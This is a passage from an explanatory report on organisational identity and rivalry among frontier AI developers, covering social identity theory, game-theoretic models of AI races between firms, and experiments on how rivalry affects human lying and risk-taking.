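# Organisational identity and rivalry among AI developers

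## What organisational identity and rivalry mean, and who the developers are

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They sell similar products, often to the same customers, but describe themselves differently, as the safe one, the fast one, the open one, the American one or the Chinese one. These descriptions often make sense only in comparison with a competitor. Organisational identity is what an organisation's members believe is central, lasting and distinctive about it. Rivalry is competition with a particular opponent, where a shared history makes winning matter more than the tangible stakes alone would. Researchers developed both ideas by studying ordinary firms, sports teams and groups of students. The ideas matter for AI because developers watch each other while deciding how fast to build systems that several of their own leaders have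 called dangerous, and how much testing to do first.

### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. This report is mainly about six companies, most of them at that level and the rest close behind.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It is now a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit foundation, and Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity.

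A group of OpenAI staff left in 2021 to start Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in it, but neither controls it.

Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It started in London in 2010 as DeepMind, an independent laboratory. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with an in-house AI group in 2023. Its stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

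Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded Facebook in 2004, controls most of its shareholder votes. For years Meta presented itself as the champion of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since 2025 it has talked more about "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. The company makes the chatbot Grok and says it wants to understand the universe and build AI that seeks the truth. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, and news reports now call the AI company SpaceXAI.

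DeepSeek is a Chinese company that Liang Wenfeng started in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded. The company releases open-weight models and describes itself as a research company pursuing general intelligence over the long term.

Going by these self-descriptions, Anthropic claims a safety-focused identity, meaning that it sees itself as existing mainly to make AI safe. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are closer to a capability-focused identity, in which a developer sees itself as existing mainly to build and spread the most capable AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind claim some of each.

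### What counts as an identity

Organisational identity is usually defined, following Stuart Albert and David Whetten (1985), as what is central, enduring and distinctive about an organisation. A laboratory's good canteen may be enduring and distinctive, but it isn't central, because the laboratory would be the same organisation without it. *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) treats identity as the members' collective answer to the question of who they are as an organisation.

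A group's view of what makes it distinctive depends on whom it compares itself with. Ashforth and colleagues describe a study in which psychology students saw intelligence as what set their group apart from art students, and creativity as what set it apart from physics students. Anthropic can likewise see itself as the cautious company when compared with OpenAI and as an American company when compared with DeepSeek, without changing anything about itself.

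Scholars dispute the "enduring" part of the definition. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argue that identity is fairly fluid because members keep adjusting it to how outsiders see them, and that this helps organisations change. It seems safest to require only that members believe the trait is lasting. The definition then still covers a company that keeps one mission statement for ten years while its staff slowly come to mean something else by it.

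Albert and Whetten also allowed for organisations with two identities, either held by different departments or shared by every member. They warned that a leader who personifies only one identity risks losing members' confidence, especially in a crisis. A company that is both a research laboratory and a commercial business is an obvious candidate for a dual identity.

### Why members care

Organisational identity matters largely because many employees treat it as more than a marketing question, and social identity theory explains why. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) begin by assuming that people want to think well of themselves. Part of how people see themselves comes from the groups they belong to, so they want to think well of those groups too. They can judge a group only by comparing it with another on a quality that both value, so they want their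 own group to compare favourably.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers split people into two groups at random but told them that the split reflected a trivial test result. Each person then divided money between pairs of strangers, knowing only each stranger's code number and group. The participants never met, could not award money to themselves, and had no quarrel with the other group, yet they favoured their own. When they had to choose between more money for their own group and a wider lead over the other, they tended to choose the wider lead. A wish to be fair limited their favouritism, but they still favoured their own group even when the experimenters told them that the groups were random.

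Critics objected that the design encourages the result, because people given group labels will guess that the experimenter wants them to compete. Tajfel and Turner reply that hardly any subjects guessed the hypothesis, and that the objection doesn't explain why people should guess "compete" so much more readily than "cooperate". This seems to me a sound defence of the finding, though it leaves open how far that readiness depends on culture.

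A more serious worry is that such groups are unlike a company with investors and a payroll. Tajfel and Turner distinguish "realistic" competition, over money or other prizes, from "social" competition, over who is better, and they accept that the two usually occur together outside the laboratory. The theory still predicts that comparable outsiders will matter most to a group. In an experiment with 144 undergraduates, Turner had small groups of either arts or science students discuss an issue and then rate each other's work. On some measures, though not all, they marked down a group from their own field more than a group from the other field.

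Ashforth and Mael (1989) applied the theory to employers in *Social identity theory and the organization*. They define identification as a perception of oneness with a group, and argue that it grows with the group's prestige, its distinctiveness and the salience of outsiders. On this account, a visible rival makes staff identify more strongly with their own company.

The tie can harm the company. In *Organizational Images and Member Identification*, Dutton, Dukerich and Harquail (1994) describe employees of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey while the press was attacking its treatment of homeless people in its bus terminal. Even staff who worked nowhere near the terminal had to answer for it at neighbourhood cookouts. Dutton and colleagues propose that members who see their organisation act against its identity start to question what it is really about, and that a bad enough public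 image may lead them to withdraw or resign. They illustrate this model with examples but do not test it in the article.

People also identify with things other than their employer. In *Back to the Future* (2024), written 35 years after their original article, Ashforth and Mael say they would now give more room to these other attachments because such attachments often matter more. This is plausibly true in AI, where a researcher may care more about AI safety as a field than about their employer.

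### Rivalry and ordinary competition

Structural competition is a situation in which one party's gain is another's loss, whoever the parties are. Replace one opponent with another of equal strength and nothing changes. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Whatever it takes*, argue that rivalry is different because it attaches to one opponent and carries a history. It can outlive the prize: the tennis players Pete Sampras and Andre Agassi were still going at each other in charity matches more than a decade after they had anything to win. It can also be one-sided, since all it requires is that one party feels it. (It affects conduct too, including honesty, which is a subject with its own experiments.)

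A company's rival and its biggest threat can be different companies. In the strategy+business interview *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry*, Gavin Kilduff says that in the 1980s the big three American carmakers were so intent on beating one another that they did not take Japanese manufacturers seriously until the Japanese companies had won a huge share of the market.

In *The Psychology of Rivalry* (2010), Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw argue that three conditions breed rivalry: similarity, repeated contests and close results. Similarity matters because people measure themselves against others like them, and because similar competitors often want the same title, such as best university in the region. Repeated contests matter because their effects on the competitors accumulate, even after each result has ceased to matter. Close results keep people thinking about how things might have gone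 and lead them to expect another close contest.

They tested this on American college basketball, asking student sportswriters at 73 universities how strongly their team felt about each opponent, on a scale from 0 to 10. To check the writers' answers, they asked players and coaches at 11 of the universities the same question, and the two sets of answers matched closely (a correlation of 0.89). Teams felt more rivalry towards opponents they resembled, had played more often and had beaten or lost to by narrow margins. Kilduff later found the same pattern when he asked members of the public about their own competitors. These findings are correlations, and business mostly lacks basketball's fixed schedule and clear score.

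How well do AI developers fit?

- Similarity: very well for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the same kind of product and hire from the same pool of researchers, and less well for DeepSeek, which works in another country under another government.
- Repeated contests: well for all six, since each new model brings a fresh round of comparisons on public tests, though most of these contests date only from 2023.
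- Close results: well among the leading American companies, where a lead may last weeks or months, and less well for DeepSeek, which has usually been some months behind.

By this reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic should be the fiercest rivals, and their shared past should add to the rivalry. Kilduff and colleagues also suggest that a difference can breed rivalry if it concerns something central to both sides' identities. Safety would be such a difference, though nobody had tested the idea when they wrote.

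Firms that meet in several markets sometimes compete less aggressively with each other. Kilduff and colleagues attribute this to fear of retaliation and say the feeling of rivalry remains. Google competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and supplies it with computing power, so polite relations between the two would be weak evidence of how their staff feel.

### Shared identity

A shared identity is a sense, common to members of rival organisations, of belonging to the same wider group, such as a profession or a nation. Muzafer Sherif ran the classic experiment with boys at holiday camps. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, he reports that two groups in frustrating competition came to despise each other and kept apart even during pleasant activities. Giving the groups shared goals reduced the tension.

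Later psychologists, including Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, explained such results by a change in whom people count as "us" and "them". According to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, groups that depend on each other and cooperate come to see themselves as one larger group, and their attitudes to each other improve. The old groups do not disappear, so staff of two AI companies could think of themselves as fellow safety researchers and still want their own company's model to win.

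A common opponent, like a shared goal, can unite rivals. Tajfel and Turner note that competition with outsiders tends to raise morale and cooperation within a group. If two rivals face the same outsider, they may come together as one larger group, as when American developers speak of a race with China. But this may make cooperation easier among American companies while making it harder between them and Chinese ones, because this kind of unity needs an adversary, unlike a shared goal such as preventing an accident that would hurt everybody.

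### Claimed and constraining identities

Leaders routinely announce what makes their organisation special, and Dutton and colleagues point out that these announcements can shape how members see the organisation whether or not they are accurate. Anyone trying to predict what a company will do needs to know whether they are accurate. Even sincere identification, according to Ashforth and colleagues, makes matching behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. For example, an accountant with firm principles may still falsify the books under pressure from a manager.

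It helps to distinguish an identity that a company only claims from one that constrains it. Slogans, mission statements and advertising are claims, and a company gives up little to make them. An identity constrains a company when the company gives something up for it, for example by refusing revenue, holding back a model it could have released, or losing staff who leave because they think it has breached what it stood for. This test applies to each of the six developers, however they describe themselves.

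The test is hard to apply. A company may hold back a model because it is unreliable or too expensive to run, and then describe the delay as caution. Refusing one customer can attract others. People resign over pay and personal quarrels as well as principle, and people who object may stay because they would have to give up valuable shares if they left. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies or from former employees, both of whom have reasons to present events in their own favour. A case is most convincing when the sacrifice was large, the company could not have expected to profit from it, and someone with no stake confirms what happened.

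An identity can constrain a company without making it cautious. If staff see their company as the one that ships first, a six-month delay for testing may make them quit.

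## Mathematical models of racing and hostility between teams

Several researchers have used simplified models of races between AI developers to work out what each developer would do if it pursued its own interests. Building a model requires researchers to state their assumptions, and the models' results differ in useful ways, for example on whether adding a competitor makes a race more dangerous. The models cannot show how OpenAI or Anthropic actually behave.

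### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

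A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, a rival's safe win is as good for the team as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice.

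### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's margin over the second team. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. With a lead of 0.2, for example, the second team would have to accept a chance of disaster more than 20 percentage points higher than the leader's.

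If the second team just overtakes, its expected payoff is about s − Δ, the probability that its own AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team then gets 1 − e, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. It has no reason to go lower, because that would increase its risk when it is winning anyway. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

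With a lead of 0.2, the rule gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's payoff, whether or not it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

When enmity is 1, the second team would drop every precaution to win, so the leader can take only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead.

This matches the rule that Armstrong and colleagues state without showing the intermediate steps. It also reproduces their formula for the overall chance of disaster. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, so the average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1). When μ is smaller than e, the chance of disaster should then be 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

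The e in the condition is the second team's enmity, since the leader only has to consider what would tempt that team to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the algebra implies that the leader's own enmity has no effect on its safety. A company that bears no grudge may therefore still cut corners because the company behind it is hostile. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also treat the follower's hostility as important. In their model of competing states, a laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that the competitors are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable.

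### More teams and more information

With full information, extra teams make the race more dangerous by shrinking the typical lead. If μ and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The danger also rises with the number of teams when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the danger if μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

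The paper's most surprising result is that the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that doesn't know its relative position expects a small cut in safety to improve its odds of winning only slightly, whereas a team that knows it is nearly level with its rival expects the same cut to decide the race.

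Private information can be more or less dangerous than public information. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory, and that competitors ease off when they learn they are far apart but compete harder when they learn they are close. Real AI development surely involves a good deal of luck, so the earlier result is weak grounds for telling companies to keep their capabilities secret.

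### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The firms place enormous value on being first.

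If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and catastrophe is more likely when it does. This competition is structural, so the result would be the same if the firms' leaders were close friends.

Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, using numbers that are not from the paper, suppose that a firm values a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at −2, and that AGI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe whoever builds it. Winning is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so every firm would rather that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still bears the risk of catastrophe, worth −0.8, so a firm with a one-in-four chance of winning stays in, because its expected value is then −0.65.

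According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

The authors find that four kinds of policy can help in some circumstances:

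- Consolidation leaves fewer firms and so moves resources back towards safety.
- A credible commitment by one firm to go slower and spend more on safety leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.
- A public project that puts safety first offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.
- Limits on resources such as computing power have mixed effects. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on which side of the critical market size the industry is on. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, so a limit could backfire.

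The commitment result holds only if the commitment is credible, because a competitor has no reason to slow down in response to a promise that the other firm can quietly drop.

An earlier paper by one of the same authors, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete by pushing an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which everyone's survival is at risk. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the group less reckless. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), competition can push firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are alike, but it can also make them hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. The claim that more competitors increase the danger is therefore less certain than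 the claim that close competition does.

### Developers that copy one another

The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors have been building evolutionary models of AI races since 2020. In an evolutionary model, developers follow simple strategies, such as always working safely or always cutting corners, instead of working out an equilibrium. More successful strategies then spread through the population.

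Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, place this work among models in which the advantage of being first makes unsafe development attractive to each developer even though it raises the chance of harm. Later models in the series examine how incentives, regulation and differences between developers affect how common unsafe work becomes. In these models, corner-cutting can become normal without anyone planning it or disliking anyone, simply because developers notice that careless competitors are doing well.

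The researchers say these earlier models often left out developers who respond to what their opponent did last. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in rivalry, and the researchers set out to fix it after running a behavioural experiment.

### Where enmity comes from

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a single fixed number, which combines at least three different things. The first is the size of the prize, which is a matter of structural competition. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to firms and suggests that a firm may mind losing less if the first-mover advantage is weak. The second is distrust of what the rival would do with its AI. The third is dislike built up over a shared history, and only this is rivalry in the psychological sense.

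A follower's distrust of the leader's precautions can reduce safety as much as enmity does. In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2, the follower had an enmity of 0.2, and the leader could maintain complete safety. If the follower comes to believe that the leader's precautions are only half as good as they look, staying behind is worth 0.4s to it instead of 0.8s, where s is the leader's safety level. The follower then does better by overtaking whenever s − 0.2 > 0.4s, or when s is above one third. The leader therefore has to cut its safety from 1 to about 0.33, just as it would if the follower's enmity had risen to 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues don't take this step, but it follows from their payoffs.

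A team that believes only it can build AI safely may rationally behave as though it hated its rivals, so a safety-focused identity can make a race worse. Anthropic has justified competing at the frontier partly by arguing that less careful developers would otherwise lead. Such a belief may be correct, but it is also convenient for any company that wants to compete, and if two companies hold it about each other, at least one is mistaken.

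Enmity also changes during a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country or company that speeds up because it expects hostility may create that hostility. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But their model doesn't include how events during the race, such as a broken promise, a public insult or a joint project, would raise or lower it.

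On the same scale, a disaster is also no worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit in a model of two states that each choose either to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is costly enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is less costly, they race, especially when they are nearly level. At some costs in between, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it.

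*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, everyone bears the cost of a catastrophe, so that cost cancels out when each side decides how soon to deploy. These results probably conflict less than they seem. The prospect of a shared disaster deters a developer only to the extent that its own restraint makes the disaster less likely, and a developer that expects others to build the same thing a month later will think its restraint achieves very little.

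### Races in which developers can respond

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its level of safety once. But real developers can watch each other and adjust, and two models from 2026 suggest that this ability matters a great deal.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing (slowing down enough for safety research to keep up) is stable and all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable.

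One of their examples falls in this middle range. Against a rival that will race regardless, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3448, relative to its starting profit, by racing. It would earn 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing, so it races from the start and gains about 1.5%. If the same firm expects its rival to match its restraint, both settle into pacing and both are better off. Neither firm dislikes the other in either version. The outcome depends on what the leader believes about its rival, and a bad shared history would affect that sort of belief.

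The model also gives a reason to favour openness. If firms can hide their internal AI models for a while before deploying them, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. Unless the risk is very high, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues less than it seems to, because their teams learn how strong a rival is and can then only choose a safety level, whereas these firms learn what a rival has done and can respond.

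Openness still has a drawback in a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first.

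### Predictions for the cases

The models are too simple to say how many weeks of testing a developer will skip. They do imply patterns that should show up in the record if the models are roughly right:

- Developers should loosen or delay safeguards when a rival draws level, and be more careful when they are well ahead.
- For a given lead, the leader should cut more when the developer just behind is hostile or distrustful. The leader's own hostility should matter less.
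- Developers that think their rivals are reckless should race harder, including those with a safety-focused identity.
- The arrival of a well-funded newcomer should push existing developers towards speed. Polborn's earlier model predicts the opposite once there are already two competitors, so this one is a real test.
- Leaders should support rules that bind everyone while declining to slow down alone.
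- Rivals should respond to commitments that are costly to break and ignore the rest. Joint pacing should be easier when developers can see each other's internal models.

Most of these would hold even among developers with no feelings about each other, so confirming them would not show that rivalry matters. Better evidence would be a developer that faced two competitors of similar strength and took more risks, or turned down a useful agreement, only when dealing with the one it had a history with.

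## Experiments on rivalry, risk and cheating

Psychologists can keep the task and the prize the same, change only the opponent, and see whether people treat a rival differently, a comparison that is hard to make among companies. These experiments have mostly found more lying and risk-taking against rivals, though the size of the effect varies a lot and one team has found less cheating. None of them involved AI. A 2026 experiment put people in a simplified AI race, but the players were strangers, so it is evidence about racing rather than rivalry.

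### Dishonesty towards rivals

The main evidence comes from four studies that Kilduff and colleagues published in 2016. The first used records of 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, between 2002 and 2009. The researchers counted two teams as rivals if they came from the same city. They measured misconduct by the yellow and red cards that referees showed for offences such as dangerous tackles and faked falls. Matches between rivals averaged 6.03 yellow cards, against 4.25 in other matches, and 0.50 red cards, against 0.33.

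The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the teams' league positions, recent form, crowd size, winning margin and how readily the referee usually gave cards. But the published statistics imply that only about 45 to 50 of the matches were between teams from the same city, so the red-card result depends on roughly two dozen sendings-off. Referees may also be stricter in matches they expect to turn nasty. Kilduff and colleagues think this unlikely, because referees train to apply one standard and their careers depend on it. They accept that match records cannot prove that rivalry caused the misconduct, so they also ran experiments.

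In the first experiment, 70 students at Ohio State University each played a short game against a computer presented as a student from another university. That university was either Michigan, Ohio State's traditional rival, or one of two universities of similar academic standing, Berkeley and Virginia. One option in the game paid the Ohio State student 80 cents and the opponent 40, and the other did the reverse. Only the Ohio State student knew which was which. The student then told the opponent which option would supposedly pay the opponent more, and lying would probably earn the student an extra 40 cents.

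After the researchers excluded five people who suspected a trick, 12 of the 24 students facing Michigan had lied (50%), compared with 5 of the 41 other students (12%). The difference is large, but the groups were small, so its exact size is very uncertain. How much the students disliked the other university had no measurable effect on whether they lied.

In the next experiment, conducted online, 101 adults each played the owner of a car dealership who was selling repair equipment to another dealer in town. Everyone had a $25,000 offer from a third party, a small financial reason to exaggerate it, and an assurance that the buyer would not find out. Some read that the two dealers had been close competitors for 20 years, and others read that the buyer had opened only recently. Among those facing a longtime competitor, 56% used some form of deception, compared with 33% of those facing a new dealer.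 Almost all of the difference came from vague deception, such as calling the offer very generous or hinting at several bidders. Similar shares of the two groups gave outright false figures (28% and 24%).

In the last study, 243 adults each thought of a real person and imagined the same negotiation with them. Deception was most common among those who thought of a rival (47%), followed by those who thought of a non-rival competitor (25%) or an acquaintance (19%). The difference between the last two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Competition without rivalry therefore increased lying little or not at all, although it made people somewhat more willing to consider dubious tactics listed in a questionnaire.

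The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Study | Measure | Non-rival | Rival | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serie A matches | Yellow cards per match | 4.25 | 6.03 | 0.91 |
| Serie A matches | Red cards per match | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Ohio State students | Share who lied | 12% | 50% | 1.09 |
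| Dealers with an invented history | Share who deceived | 33% | 56% | 0.49 |
| Dealers imagining a real person | Share who deceived | 25% | 47% | about 0.48 |
| Dealers imagining a real person | Willingness to use unethical tactics (1 to 7) | 2.89 | 3.35 | 0.43 |

Kilduff and colleagues also used the last study to look for an explanation. People who had thought of a rival said their self-worth depended more on how they did against that person, and they cared more about having higher status. Both concerns were associated with a stronger focus on winning, which included caring more about whether they won than about how, and that focus was associated with more deception. The proposed explanation is that concerns about self-worth and status strengthen the focus on winning, which leads to unethical conduct. Feeling threatened does not seem to play a part, since people did not find rivals more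 threatening than other competitors.

The order of events in this chain is an assumption, because participants answered the questions about their feelings after writing their opening message. Someone who has just lied to a rival has a reason to say that winning mattered a lot.

### Risk-taking against rivals

Cutting a safety test may be risky without being dishonest. In *Going for It on Fourth Down*, To, Kilduff and colleagues (2018) studied risks that break no rules, starting with those taken in the National Football League (NFL), the top American football league. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point, which worked 98.6% of the time, or try for two points, which worked 45.7% of the time. The averages are close (0.99 and 0.91 points), but the second option is much riskier. Teams face a similar choice on fourth down, their last attempt to move the ball ten yards. They can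 kick the ball, usually to push the opponent back or score a few points, or they can try to keep it and risk giving it to the opponent in a better position.

The researchers analysed 11,076 decisions about whether to try for two points and 35,870 fourth-down decisions from 2002 to 2010. Teams tried for two points 6.67% of the time against rivals and 4.86% of the time against others, a relative increase of 37%. They went for it on fourth down 12.96% of the time against rivals and 12.10% against others, a relative increase of 7%. These gambles were no more likely to succeed against rivals, so better odds do not explain the difference.

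These effects are fairly small in absolute terms, at less than two percentage points and less than one percentage point respectively. Rivalry had a significant relationship with either decision only when the analysis adjusted for each team's usual appetite for risk and for differences between seasons. The adjustments are sensible, since some coaches gamble far more than others, but the finding's dependence on them makes it more fragile than it would seem from the 37% figure alone.

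The football data give mixed support to the race models' prediction that developers would be more careful when well ahead. Rivalry had no detectable effect on fourth-down decisions when a team led by 14 points or more, a lead with which teams win 92% of games. The researchers did not find this pattern for two-point attempts.

In a laboratory experiment at the University of Arizona, To and colleagues then invited only students who felt strongly about both their own university and its rival, Arizona State, and asked them to arrive in university clothing. The opponent, who worked for the researchers, wore a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado, a competitor that Arizona students care much less about. Before playing, both players spent five minutes writing about relations between the two universities.

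The game used 32 face-down cards, 30 of which earned 10 points each. Turning over either of the other two wiped out the points for that round, and players could stop whenever they liked. Over the four rounds that counted, students facing a rival turned over an average of 81 cards, compared with 69 for the others. The analysis included 137 students, and the effect was fairly large (d = 0.68).

The extra risk also lowered the students' expected scores under the rules the researchers gave them. Under those rules, a player who stops after 10 or 11 cards has the highest average score, about 47 points a round. Stopping after 17 cards, roughly what students did against Colorado, gives an average of 36. Stopping after 20, roughly what they did against Arizona State, gives 27. The students could not learn this from experience, because the researchers had rigged the four rounds so that the losing cards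 came near the end. A $1 prize for beating the opponent might justify some additional risk, but the prize was the same in both groups.

Part of the explanation seems to be physical. Students' heart rates rose by about 8 beats a minute when they faced a rival and by 3 when they faced someone else, and students whose heart rates rose more turned over more cards. Those facing a rival also reported thinking more about possible gains, though no less about possible losses.

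Ordinary competition may not have the same effect. Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson, in *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, gave a version of the card task to 115 people and found that competing made no overall difference to their risk-taking. They think that competition excites some people and threatens others, and that these reactions cancel out. If that is correct, a known rival may have an effect because it shifts most people's risk-taking in the same direction. However, no single experiment has compared all the conditions, so this explanation relies on comparing results from two laboratories.

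### Rivals who are watching

Later studies suggest that rivalry can instead reduce cheating. For *The brothers are watching*, Mo and Andiappan ran one experiment and three surveys with working professionals. People exposed to rivalry at work felt that their peers were monitoring them more closely, and people who felt monitored cheated less. Rivalry had a stronger effect on feeling monitored among employees who had a poor relationship with their supervisor, perhaps because they could expect less protection if a colleague reported them.

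The disagreement with Kilduff and colleagues is probably due to differences in who can see the cheating. The dealers in the negotiation knew that the buyer would not discover the lie, whereas a rival at the next desk may notice and have good reason to report it. An audience is clearly not enough to prevent cheating, since Serie A players misbehaved more against rivals in front of a referee and a crowd. But a yellow card is a mild penalty, and home fans may enjoy the foul. Being watched is likely to restrain people only if the observer can bring about serious consequences for them.

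*Peer Effects in Unethical Behavior* reports that working alongside others generally kept people honest, even under light supervision. But when supervision was light and a few workers finished a task unusually quickly to win a social reward, cheating rose across the whole group. One suspiciously fast competitor could lower everyone's standards in this way, even if nobody felt any rivalry.

AI developers can see a competitor's release dates, prices and published test results, but usually not which tests it shortened. If the effect that Mo and Andiappan describe applies to companies at all, it should make developers more careful about what competitors can check and have little influence on the rest.

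### An AI race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them at random and told them that each represented a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player chose: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After each round, the players saw each other's choice and position.

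The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which took away everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

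These rules produce the following average earnings for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both always choose Safe | Each player, if both always choose Unsafe | A player who always chooses Unsafe against one who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At the two higher levels, both players would earn far more if both stayed safe. But a player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit, because a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race beats them by half a step. That choice carries a setback risk of only about 7% when the maximum risk is 60%.

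The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Among the 338 participants in the analysis, the share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards was 56% in both groups. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no sign of this.

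Unsafe choices were more common (64%) when the maximum was 10%. However, the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results and recruited it from a noticeably different mix of countries. The difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some pattern by chance.

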